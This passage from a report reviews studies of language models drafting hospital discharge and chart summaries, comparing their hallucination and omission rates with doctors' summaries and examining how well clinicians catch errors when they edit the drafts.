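In the second round, doctors judged the plan accurate in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for the clinical summary. Carenzo and colleagues explain that doctors rarely record completing a task, so the model had to infer which actions were still outstanding. Different specialists also left conflicting plans, which the model sometimes failed to combine. Removing dates from the notes to protect patients' privacy also made the order of events harder to follow, but a tool in routine use would have the dates.

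### Why the results differ

London's results were the most favourable, and the quality of the doctors' summaries is a more likely explanation than the strength of the model. London used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of the GPT-4o that the Groningen hospital used.

The harm scores give a rough way to compare the hospitals. At UCSF, the doctors' narratives averaged 0.36. Even if every narrative below 3 had scored 0, the share scoring 3 or more could not have exceeded

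0.36 ÷ 3 = 0.12, or 12%.

The model's average score of 0.84 at UCSF means that at most 28% of its summaries could have scored 3 or more. In London, 26.2% of the model's summaries and 45.1% of the doctors' scored 3 or more. If the two studies used similar scales, the models could have been about equally risky, but the London doctors' summaries must have been much worse than those at UCSF. Yesil does not describe the London scale, and a score of 3 may have meant something milder there. That would not change the gap between the model and the doctors in London.

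Differences in who writes the summaries may contribute. Carenzo and colleagues recruited doctors in their first two years after qualifying because these doctors routinely write discharge summaries at these hospitals. A model's summary can compare well with one that a new doctor wrote at the end of a busy shift and still be worse than one written carefully.

A trial on simulated cases, *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (2026), was less favourable to a model working alone. The model's discharge summaries scored lowest in most areas of quality, although they matched those of unaided clinicians for potential harm and fitness for clinical use. Clinicians who worked with the model did best, averaging 7.8 out of 10 for overall quality. Clinicians in a trial know that someone will mark their work, so they may take more care than doctors on a ward.

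#### Pairs of summaries and access to the record

UCSF and Groningen reviewers saw two summaries of the same stay. If the doctor's summary mentions a lung nodule and the model's does not, the omission is easy to spot. In London, each stay had only one summary, so a reviewer had to find the nodule in the record to notice it was missing. This could partly explain why the model scored lower than doctors on completeness in the paired studies but higher in London. It doesn't explain why the doctors did so badly in London, since their omissions would also have been harder to notice.

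An unpaired study can also mislead if one group of patients is more complicated than the other. This is unlikely to explain the 22-point gap, because each group had roughly 650 stays and the analysis adjusted the differences in the secondary ratings.

Reviewers need the patient's record most when they judge correctness. The Groningen reviewers identified no hallucinations, but they had no notes to check the summaries against. They could recognise a statement that was medically implausible or contradicted the other summary, but an invented appointment with a cardiologist is plausible, and the doctor's version might not mention appointments. At the UCSF model's rate of 0.23 hallucinations per narrative, 292 summaries would contain about 67. The Groningen tool may have done better than that, but its reviewers would have had little chance of telling whether it did.

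Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors, like the Groningen raters, read discharge summaries without the full record. The ratings are therefore useful for judging how a summary comes across to the person who receives it, but they are poor evidence that its contents are true.

Even reviewers who have the record may not read all of it. In the development study, doctors took about 10 minutes to evaluate each case, and the hospital stays averaged 15 days. If the reviewers in the larger London study worked at a similar pace, they could probably have checked a summary's main statements but would have struggled to search every note for omissions.

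#### Length of stay and instructions

At least half of the London patients stayed for three days or less, while all the UCSF patients stayed for at least three. Shorter stays produce fewer notes and changes of plan, so a model has less to leave out. Carenzo and colleagues found no clear link between length of stay and willingness to sign, but they had only 48 ratings in that analysis and could easily have missed one.

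The instructions also differed. Epic wrote a single generic prompt for all 16 departments in the Groningen study, and the hospital could not change it. The London template had a separate section for the plan, while nine of Groningen's 20 least complete summaries lacked a plan. A required heading makes it harder for the model to skip a subject, though the model can still list the wrong actions under it. The UCSF researchers suggest that instructions with more emphasis on completeness could have reduced their model's omissions but made its narratives longer.

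None of the studies had blind reviewers compare two prompts on the same stays, so it is unclear how much of London's advantage came from the template. Doctors at the London hospitals also shaped the template around their own idea of a good summary, so reviewers elsewhere who expect something different might score the same summaries lower.

#### Counting errors and deciding whether to sign

A narrative with three small omissions does badly in an error count, but a doctor might still sign it after adding a line or two. UCSF reviewers found more errors in the model's narratives and still rated their overall quality about the same as the doctors'. The London summaries could therefore have a high sign-off rate and still contain a fairly large number of small errors. The studies conflict more directly on potential harm, where the model did worse than the doctors at UCSF but better than the doctors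 in London.

### Long stays, live use and patients' outcomes

None of these studies shows how models perform on long or intensive care stays. The UCSF study included only stays of up to six days, and its exclusion of patients who changed specialty probably removed most of those who needed intensive care. The Groningen study did not report length of stay. The London sample may have included some long stays, but its median was three days, so it gives little information about patients who spend five weeks in hospital under four teams. The Groningen tool's summaries varied little in length, which suggests a particular risk for such patients, since a tool that rarely writes more than 170 words would have to leave out much more of their care.

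The studies also tested the model's text before any doctor had edited it. Small and colleagues examined the editing stage at New York University. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a 10-week pilot of the MedAgentBrief tool on a Stanford ward.

Only the UCSF study included doctors who normally receive discharge summaries, and it had just eight. The London team plans to study whether family doctors find the model's summaries useful.

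None of these studies followed patients to see whether the summaries affected their care. They could not have compared outcomes, because only the doctors' summaries had been used. A trial comparing outcomes would need to send some patients' family doctors model-drafted summaries and the rest doctor-written ones, then count missed results, medication errors and readmissions.

The tests also provide little evidence about medicine lists, where errors are common in discharge documents. The UCSF and Groningen studies covered narrative sections, and the London template covered the clinical summary and the plan. A model could do well in all three studies without anyone checking whether it can correctly list the drugs a patient should take at home.

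## Whole-record summaries at UC San Diego and Stanford

A chart summary may have to cover years of care at several hospitals, whereas a discharge summary covers one stay. The version of Epic's tool that UC San Diego tested in 2024 could take in only a few notes at a time. ChatEHR, which Stanford built and opened to its doctors in September 2025, can process a record of 20 million tokens. The two hospitals used different models and counted errors differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The figures still help to distinguish errors caused by giving a model too little of the record from errors that remain when it has nearly all of it.

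### Epic's tool at UC San Diego

Kahl and colleagues collected feedback in August and September 2024, before the hospital put the tool into use. Ten physicians, six from emergency medicine and four from primary care, tried it on recent patient records in a test environment. They could select hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. The model was OpenAI's original GPT-4 from March 2023, which had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together. The tool used the same fixed prompt for every department.

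The physicians had to mark each summary as positive or negative and could add a comment. They marked 133 of 208 summaries (64%) as positive and commented on 147. Two doctors trained in informatics then sorted the comments by subject, and a single comment could raise several points.

| Subject of the comment | Times raised |
|---|---|
| Praise for accurate or relevant content | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
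| Token limit and other technical limits | 27 |
| Formatting | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| Hallucination or other false information | 5 |
| Slow, repetitive or possibly biased | 6 |

These counts include only what the physicians noticed and typed, so they are not error rates, and the true number of omissions is probably higher than 46. Kahl and colleagues also found that some summaries with a positive mark had critical comments, so a positive mark does not reliably mean that a summary had no problems.

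### Truncation and a single prompt

The token limit caused omissions before the model wrote anything. At the Columbia average of about 630 tokens per note, the window would have held roughly a dozen notes, but one San Diego doctor could fit in only two. Notes that long are a sign of note bloat, and Kahl and colleagues cite research that found notes grew 60% longer over a decade. Suppose a patient has recently seen a cardiologist, a kidney specialist and a cancer specialist. The doctor has to choose which notes to leave out, often without having read them. If the cancer specialist's note is left out, the summary may never mention the cancer, even if it summarises the other two notes accurately.

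A larger context window would solve that problem, but it would not prevent the many omissions of facts that were in notes the model had received. For example, one summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes listed the assessment.

The single prompt is a likely cause of this second kind of omission. An emergency doctor seeing a patient with chest pain wants the last heart scan and the current blood thinner, while a family doctor may care more about an overdue screening test. The same instruction for both gives the model little information about what is relevant, so it can include unimportant details and omit important ones. A physician interested in a patient's colonoscopy got a list that included hay fever, bunions, chickenpox and infertility. Another summary left out a patient's premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual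 syndrome, although her doctors had changed her medicines because of it. The physician wondered whether the model was biased against symptoms that affect women, but a single case can't settle that.

Kahl and colleagues think the shared prompt probably contributed to the omissions and suggest separate prompts for each department. They did not test any, so it is unclear how many of the 46 omissions a better prompt would have prevented.

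In one of the five comments about false information, a physician noted that the summary had changed the grade of the patient's aortic valve narrowing from "severe" to "moderate". The article's discussion seems to describe the reverse, but the physician's comment is clear. The physician also said that the summary left out a review of earlier heart scans. This made the wrong grade harder to catch, because a reader could have checked it against the scan results.

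### How ChatEHR assembles a record

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford came to build its own tool, ChatEHR. In January 2024 the hospital launched a secure web page where staff could use language models with patient data, but they had to copy text from the chart and paste it in. ChatEHR opens as a tab inside the patient's record. The user types a question or a request, such as "summarise this patient's history", and the software goes through four steps.

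1. **Gathering the record.** The software fetches the patient's data in real time, mostly in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health information. According to Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025), early versions relied on a database that updated only overnight, so they would have missed the day's results. ChatEHR can also bring in records from other hospitals, and more than half of sessions used them.
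2. **Choosing sources and dates.** Before the chat begins, the user selects the types of data, such as notes, laboratory results and medication orders, and a range of dates. About a third of sessions included every type.
3. **Routing by length.** The software counts the tokens in the selected data and uses the count to choose a model.
4. **Splitting.** If the data exceed the model's context window, the software divides them into chunks, sends the chunks to the model in parallel and combines the replies.

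Two of these steps can themselves cause omissions. If a doctor selects only the past year, a drug reaction from 2019 may be missing from the model's input, much as it would have been under San Diego's token limit. Splitting a record can put a medication order in one chunk and the note explaining why a doctor stopped the drug in another. The final answer can then connect them only if both partial replies mention the drug. Shah and colleagues do not report errors separately for records that needed splitting, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

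Every request also includes a standing instruction. The developers wrote three versions and tried each on 50 questions about ten patients, and a physician scored the 150 answers. The winning version tells the model to use only facts in the data provided. If the answer isn't there, the model should say so and mention that it may be outside the selected dates. This helps when someone asks directly about an old drug reaction, but it is less likely to help when they ask for a general summary, because the model then has no particular missing fact to report.

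### The 2024 pilots

Before building the chat interface, Stanford tried two fixed summarising tasks between February and October 2024, with very different results.

The first pilot was in an ear, nose and throat clinic. Over six weeks, GPT-4 summarised a year of notes for 29 patients before their visits, covering symptoms, medicines, imaging and the reason for referral. Two thirds of the summaries were usable. The second pilot drafted end-of-shift summaries for nurses looking after patients with acute chest pain. It used medicines, test results and flowsheets (tables in which nurses record vital signs and other observations). Six nurses assessed the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and potential harm, and one eighth were usable.

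Shah and colleagues conclude that the nursing drafts needed much better prompts and a better selection of data. The type of data may also have mattered. In the clinic, the model condensed prose in which other clinicians had already explained what was going on. For the nurses, it had to turn tables of readings into an account of the shift and decide which changes were important. In the later dialogue tests described above, models recalled single facts far better than they followed a value over time. Both pilots were small, and GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are better evidence of how much the task matters than of what a current model could do.

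### Use since September 2025

Stanford piloted the chat interface separately in the first half of 2025, expanding from 15 users to about 150. On 9 September 2025, it opened the interface to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. To get access, they had to watch a training video, which stressed that users must verify the model's output before relying on it.

In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training, and about 100 used the tool on a typical day. Summaries were the most common request, at about 30% of queries. As of July 2026, the tool had more than 3,400 active users and over 150,000 sessions, according to the developers' web page, Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* (last updated August 2026).

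The records were very large compared with those in other studies of clinical summaries. Only about 35% of queries involved fewer than 120,000 tokens. The system processed 19 billion tokens in roughly 23,000 sessions, an average of about 800,000 tokens per session, or 100 times San Diego's limit. A few enormous records probably raise that average. The largest reach 20 million tokens, 20 times the capacity of a one-million-token context window.

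### Unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries

Stanford checked samples of real summaries before and after the launch. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the summaries with related passages from the record and sorted the unsupported claims into hallucinations and inaccuracies, defined much as they are in this report.

| | July 2025 | September to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
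| Unsupported claims per summary | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| – hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| – inaccuracies | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Summaries with one unsupported claim or none | 44% | 50% |

The errors were unevenly spread. If half of the later summaries had at most one unsupported claim, the other half must have averaged at least

2 × 2.33 − 1 = 3.66.

A doctor who has seen several clean summaries could therefore easily underestimate how bad the next one might be. The paper doesn't report how many claims a summary contained in total, so these counts can't be turned into a rate per sentence.

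Inaccuracies were more than twice as common as hallucinations. In the UCSF emergency study, where GPT-4 summarised only a single note, hallucinations were more common than inaccuracies. The studies counted errors differently, but the contrast makes sense, because years of records usually contain the right value along with many similar ones that a model can confuse with it.

A manual review of the July sample found four main kinds of error. The explanations below are illustrations, except for the confusion between heart and lung tests.

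- **The order of events.** If a summary says that a patient bled and then started a blood thinner, when the blood thinner came first, the reader loses the likely cause of the bleeding.
- **Numbers.** The model mixed up laboratory values or vital signs. Last year's creatinine in place of this week's could hide a failing kidney.
- **Who did what.** A summary might credit the cardiologist with a decision that a junior doctor made overnight. The next doctor may then be reluctant to question it.
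- **The gist of a plan.** In one kind of mistake, the model took tests for a lung problem to be tests for a heart problem. A reader may find this hard to spot, because every test in the summary may really have taken place.

The San Diego physicians reported five false statements in 147 summaries, or about 0.03 per summary. Stanford's figure is nearly 70 times as high, probably mostly because the two studies counted errors differently. At Stanford, a program looked for support for everything in the summary, while the San Diego figure comes only from doctors' comments. The Stanford figure may include errors too trivial for a doctor to report, and the checking model can itself be wrong. Even so, the gap is a reason to be sceptical of the low number of hallucinations in San Diego.

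### The errors Stanford did not count

Stanford's method checks only what the summary states, so it can't detect an omission. A one-sentence summary would get a perfect score if the sentence were correct. This gap is serious because missing information was the most common complaint about content in San Diego.

Lin and colleagues, also at Stanford, give a rough idea of what the count might leave out. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write hospital courses for 25 admissions, then showed two clinicians the ten likeliest omissions their detection program found in each. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The figure would be lower if both had to agree, but it could be higher if they had also reviewed omissions outside those ten. Writing a hospital course is a different task from most ChatEHR requests, and the model was different too. But if ChatEHR's summaries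 are anything like these, the omissions outnumber the 2.33 unsupported claims.

### What users reported

Only about 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback in the first three months, by clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down, and about two thirds of it was positive. Feedback was 73% positive for summarising a patient's history and 96% positive for identifying what was delaying a discharge. The second task is narrower and may be easier. It is also easier for the user to judge, since someone working on a discharge probably knows most of the obstacles already.

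In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) followed a system at an academic medical center from September 2025 to April 2026. They do not name the system, but they work at Stanford and the description matches ChatEHR. Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. This is lower than the 5% because it is a share of interactions, and most people who rate an answer don't rate every one.

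Unell and colleagues analysed 878 ratings after removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and tests. The system used two small, inexpensive OpenAI models, and users rejected far more answers from the older one.

| Model | Rated answers | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 324 | 46.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2025) | 554 | 25.5% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, although the two models may have served different users and requests. Queries may have been routed by record length, with shorter records going to the weaker model, GPT-4o mini. It has the smaller context window, at 128,000 tokens, and its share of the rated answers (37%) is close to the share of ChatEHR queries under 120,000 tokens (35%). This is only a guess, however, because record length by itself did no better than chance at predicting which answers users would reject.

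Ratings also depended heavily on who asked the question. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One cardiology physician who had asked for a timeline of a patient's history called the reply "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Another complained that a one-paragraph summary left out the patient's pacemaker, his earlier stents and the cardiogenic shock he had come in with (a life-threatening failure of the heart to pump enough blood).

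The nurse practitioners may have needed less detail, as Unell and colleagues suggest, or they may have known the patients less well and so missed more omissions. The ratings fit either explanation. They are useful for finding bad answers to investigate, but a thumbs up from someone who hasn't read the record is weak evidence that a summary is complete.

### What fuller access fixed

The clearest improvement is that a doctor no longer has to choose two notes out of hundreds. ChatEHR can also find information where a busy doctor might not look. A pathologist in the ChatEHR pilot had run almost 70 special stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the type of cancer. ChatEHR found that another hospital had diagnosed a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. The pathologist's team took the case to skin pathology specialists, who confirmed the diagnosis. San Diego's version of the Epic tool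 could have found this diagnosis only if someone had already selected the right note and it was one of the three types the tool could read.

Even with wider access to the record, a model must still choose what matters and work out which of several similar events a sentence refers to. Newer and stronger models have the same difficulty with Stanford records. In a September 2026 test by Cahoon and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about earlier episodes of pancreatitis in a patient who had come in with stomach pain. It reported the alcohol-related episodes of December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two more recent admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, had been normal. A doctor who saw only the confirmed episodes might too readily assume that the pain was pancreatitis again.

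In that test, models received as many of the most recent notes as fit in their context windows, and older notes were cut off. The share of facts they recovered was 16 percentage points lower when some of the evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back. ChatEHR splits the record, which should avoid the cut-off but risks separating related facts.

Doctors could recover some omissions by asking follow-up questions, for example about earlier admissions. But about three quarters of ChatEHR sessions consisted of a single request and reply. Some of those users presumably got what they needed, but others may not have known there was more to ask about.

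Links from each statement to its source would make false statements easier to check, but would not reveal what a summary had left out. Stanford was developing such links in June 2025, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinicians can 'chat' with medical records through new AI software, ChatEHR* (2025), and Shah and colleagues still listed them as a planned improvement in February 2026.

Duke University's hospitals already have a similar tool, Scout, that searches the record in several steps and attaches a citation to every claim (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*). In a randomised trial in late 2025, Scout cut task time by 37.6%, and the results were more complete and no less accurate by the trial's criteria. A manual review of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabricated content. Given the sample size, the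 true rate of fabrication could still be as high as about 1.6%, and a claim can misreport a real source without being fabricated. The result is still encouraging, and it suggests that ChatEHR's error rate is not just an unavoidable result of working with long records.

Cost can also restrict access to the full record again after the technical limits are gone. Scout originally let users search a patient's whole history, at a median cost of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the whole-history option with a two-year window. Almost a third of tasks in May had used the whole-history option. Yeh and colleagues do not say whether the change led users to miss anything.

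### Which models the tools use in late 2026

The sources describing the two tools don't name the models they currently use. Epic's web page *Artificial Intelligence* mentions "language models, like GPT-4" but no newer model. Epic's current chart summary, Insights, is part of Art, its assistant for clinicians. Epic reports that clinicians use Insights more than 16 million times a month. Probably not all of that use still relies on a model from March 2023 with an 8,192-token window, but Epic has not published an error rate for the current version alongside the usage figure.

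Epic has also been moving towards the kind of access that ChatEHR offers. Becker's reported in *What Epic is signaling for 2026* that the company planned for Art to answer questions using notes, orders, medicines, imaging and billing data from across the chart.

According to the latest published information, the ChatEHR system that Unell and colleagues studied used GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini up to April 2026. Stanford designed ChatEHR to switch between companies' models, and the August 2026 version of Shah Lab's page does not name the current ones. Both mini models were already far behind the best available by then. Switching to a stronger model could have considerably reduced the 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, but Stanford's published counts end in December 2025.

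## What doctors correct and miss when they review drafts

In hospitals that use these tools, the main safeguard is that a clinician checks and corrects each draft before anyone acts on it. Most tests, including the blind comparisons with doctors' summaries, scored the model's text before that step. They give an idea of how many errors the drafts contain, but they don't measure how many of those errors reviewers catch. A few studies have examined the editing itself, with mixed results.

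### Editing drafts at New York University

Small and colleagues studied 100 general medicine stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Each stay had two summaries of the hospital course, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by Epic's tool, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents edited the summaries without knowing which came from the model. They had 10 minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing which had begun as the model's.

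On average, the residents changed 31.5% of a model's draft and 44.8% of a doctor's text. Small and colleagues calculated this percentage as

characters added, deleted or replaced ÷ characters in the longer version (before or after editing).

The formula measures how much the residents typed, which may have little to do with how important a correction was. Changing "once a day" to "twice a day" alters three characters, or about 0.15% of a 2,000-character draft, while cutting one long paragraph could alter 20%. The percentages also favour the model because its drafts were longer than the doctors' texts, at 282 words against 226. In absolute terms, the residents changed an average of 617 characters in the model's drafts and 782 in the doctors' texts, a difference that could be due to chance.

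Light editing can mean that a draft was good or that the reviewer accepted it too readily. The hospitalists' ratings suggest some of both. They rated the edited model versions more complete than the edited doctors' versions and about equal overall, but worse on confabulations, the study's word for invented or erroneous statements.

| Which edited version had fewer confabulations? | Comparisons (out of 200) |
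|---|---|
| No difference | 129 (64.5%) |
| The doctors' version, slightly | 43 (21.5%) |
| The doctors' version, significantly | 9 (4.5%) |
| The model's version | 19 (9.5%) |

The hospitalists attributed many of the model's confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. GPT-4's context window was too small for a whole stay, so the software summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, and then summarised the differences between one day and the next. The final draft came from these summaries of summaries. Small and colleagues report that this process often put events in the wrong order, and that newer models with longer context windows make it unnecessary.

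The hospitalists saw only the edited drafts, so the study has no count of confabulations in the originals. The residents may have removed most of them or hardly any. Nobody rated how much harm the remaining confabulations could do.

### How the time limits affect the result

Ten minutes is not enough to read the record of a typical stay. At Columbia, where stays were about the same length, the main notes averaged roughly 8,900 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take about 37 minutes, so a resident could have read only about a quarter of them in ten. Reading the 282-word draft would take more than one of the three minutes for editing.

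Small and colleagues accept that these limits may have increased the number of errors left uncorrected. The same limits applied to both kinds of text but probably affected the model's drafts more. The doctors who wrote the other texts had treated the patient and were less likely to muddle the order of events, while the resident reviewing a model's draft had to work out the correct order from the record.

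The residents had also never met these patients. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, suggests that this may have made subtle errors harder to spot. For example, a doctor who stopped a patient's apixaban on Tuesday would notice straight away if the draft showed the patient taking it all week, but a resident skimming the record might miss the error.

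Unlimited time would have been unrealistic too, because doctors often have several patients to discharge and some have only just taken over the team. The result probably applies best to a hurried doctor who doesn't know the patient. It likely overstates how many errors a doctor who had been there all week would miss.

### MedAgentBrief in live use

Stanford's pilot of MedAgentBrief tested drafts in ordinary work, with doctors responsible for the patients. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool produces a summary.

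1. **Draft.** The model writes a first version from the admission note and the latest progress note.
2. **Refine.** The model goes through the remaining progress notes one at a time in date order. It adds the important information from each and tags every new statement with the note it came from.
3. **Check and cite.** The model looks for statements that the notes do not support and tries to correct them. The software then turns the tags into links to the notes.

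Before the pilot, Grolleau and colleagues tested this method on 30 stays. Senior physicians chose three facts for each stay that a good summary had to include. According to MedFactEval, the team's automatic check, GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of these facts with a single prompt and 65% with the three-step method. The method helped every model they tried, although it cost more to run. Omissions remained the most common failure, but the drafts also contained some contradictions. One said that a patient had started apixaban, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. The next doctor would not have known about the earlier treatment.

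An error can pass through all three steps if the notes that would correct it are left out. In the invented six-day stay described earlier, only the pharmacist recorded that the man had restarted apixaban. The live version of MedAgentBrief used doctors' notes, so its first draft would have taken "apixaban on hold" from the last progress note, and the later steps would not have found the restart. A doctor who checked the draft against the progress notes would have found the same false statement there.

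The pilot ran from 1 August to 11 October 2025 on a 24-bed unit, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tool wrote a new version of each draft every night, so it produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. The 11 physicians could ignore the drafts, but they used text from them in 219 discharge summaries (57%). TechTarget reports their feedback on 100 drafts.

| Physicians' feedback on the unedited draft | Drafts (out of 100) |
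|---|---|
| Omission | 25 |
| Inaccuracy | 20 |
| Hallucination | 2 |
| No potential for harm | 88 |

Physicians rated nine of the other 12 drafts as unlikely to cause even mild harm, two as likely to cause mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm.

#### Which drafts the feedback covers

The physicians gave feedback mostly on drafts they had chosen to use. They commented on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not (7%). If they tended to reject the worst drafts, the true error rates were higher than those in the table. They may also have had other reasons for not using a draft, such as having already written the summary when the email arrived. The published results don't give separate error rates for used and unused drafts, so the effect on the table's figures is unknown.

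The table also includes only errors that a physician noticed. According to the study, the omissions mostly concerned plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about a diagnosis, and details that deserved more emphasis. The study also reports that physicians could identify these omissions during review, but this is true by definition because the feedback could only include omissions that someone identified.

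Another Stanford test suggests that the drafts may have contained many more omissions than physicians reported. In the hospital courses that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for Lin and colleagues, clinicians working from a program's list of likely omissions confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary. In the pilot, physicians reported any omission in only a quarter of drafts from the same model. MedAgentBrief's more careful method and a stricter idea of what counts as an omission could each explain part of the gap. But clinicians with a list of possible omissions will also find more than a doctor who reads a draft without one.

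#### The antibiotic case

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes the draft that a physician rated as likely to cause moderate harm. The draft correctly reported that a patient had changed from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course of treatment. The oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition.

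A family doctor could have assumed that the tablets were the end of the treatment and stopped them too early. Two independent investigators reviewed the case and concluded that it posed no risk. The error is difficult to catch by checking sentences one at a time, because a link to the source would have confirmed the change to oral antibiotics. Only someone who knew about the completed course would have realised that the sentence was misleading.

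#### Time and burnout

The drafts saved less time than the physicians thought. More than 65% reported saving time, and nearly a third estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary. But in the record system's logs, of the seven physicians with earlier data, five became faster and two slower. The largest improvement was from a median of 10.7 minutes per summary to 7.8, and even that could be due to chance. Stanford's researchers think that revising a draft felt like less work than writing one.

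Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging, but only ten physicians answered both surveys, and two had higher scores afterwards. There was no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect a quieter season or the attention that comes with a pilot. A separate measure of mental workload did not change significantly, and it rose for three of the ten.

April Liang, one of the physicians and researchers, described a draft that pointed out a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the hospital stay but mattered to the family doctor. She found the drafts especially useful for complicated patients whom she met shortly before discharge, but physicians are also least able to check those patients' drafts from memory.

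Stanford kept MedAgentBrief in routine use for another six months and turned it off in April 2026, before switching to a similar tool from its record system supplier. The pilot's error rates do not apply to the replacement.

### When editing helps and when it removes information

Doctors edit for style as well as accuracy. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, a 2026 study of notes that software drafts from recorded consultations, found that clinicians often changed names, doses and details of tests. They also turned paragraphs into lists, moved information under other headings and deleted repetition. Shortening a draft makes it easier to read but can remove information that the next doctor needs.

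That may have happened in a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that they had trained further on medical text and notes from their hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases without the model. After an hour's break, they edited the model's drafts for the same cases. Three other emergency physicians rated all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

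| | Model's draft | Edited draft | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.34 | 4.23 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.45 | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Conciseness | 3.98 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Clinical usefulness | 4.16 | 4.17 | 3.85 |
| Median time to write or edit | – | 32 seconds | 69.5 seconds |

Editing made the drafts more concise but slightly less complete and correct. These small losses may not be real, because the raters saw each draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant. It is safer to conclude that half a minute of editing did not noticeably improve the drafts' accuracy.

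For five of the six physicians, the edited notes were usually closer to the model's wording than to the notes they had written themselves an hour earlier. A draft can therefore influence what a doctor includes even when the doctor is free to change everything.

Song and colleagues also checked the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one confabulation, which described a splint and dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted the invented treatment, but the least experienced one left it in. All six had an advantage over most reviewers because they had written up the same case by hand that day.

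For each of the six omissions, Song and colleagues checked whether the physicians' handwritten notes contained the missing item. It was absent from 21 of 36 notes, which they took as a sign that the omitted items were not very important. That argument is weak because doctors' own summaries often leave out important items such as pending tests. The study does not report how often the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts, which would have been a more useful test of review.

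Editing helped much more in a randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 doctors in the eye department wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six invented patients. Eight of them edited drafts from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and nine worked without a model. Specialists rated the documents from 0 to 10.

| | Unedited draft | Doctor alone | Doctor editing a draft |
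|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

In the main analysis, editing a draft had a statistically significant advantage over working alone only for the referral letters. The Kyoto drafts came from a small model filling in a template, so they probably had more obvious faults to correct than those in Seoul. The Kyoto doctors also took much longer, spending over six minutes on each edited discharge summary. Editing was about a minute faster than working alone for summaries and nearly a minute slower for referral letters, though these differences could be due to chance. Careful correction can use up the time that a draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports the same problem with drafted replies to patients.

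### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used computer advice. For example, a doctor might sign a draft containing "no known allergies" despite having seen a penicillin allergy in the admission note.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

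| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The review warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. Editing a summary is also quite different from choosing a category for an image, because the reader has to judge many statements and nothing marks the false ones.

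Fluent writing might make the bias worse. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 study of health workers' use of AI for documentation, points out that AI-generated text is fluent whether or not it is correct. A doctor's hurried note often has gaps and odd phrases that prompt a reader to check it, but a model's draft may have neither. This explanation is plausible, but the studies in the *Augmentation or erosion?* review did not test it directly.

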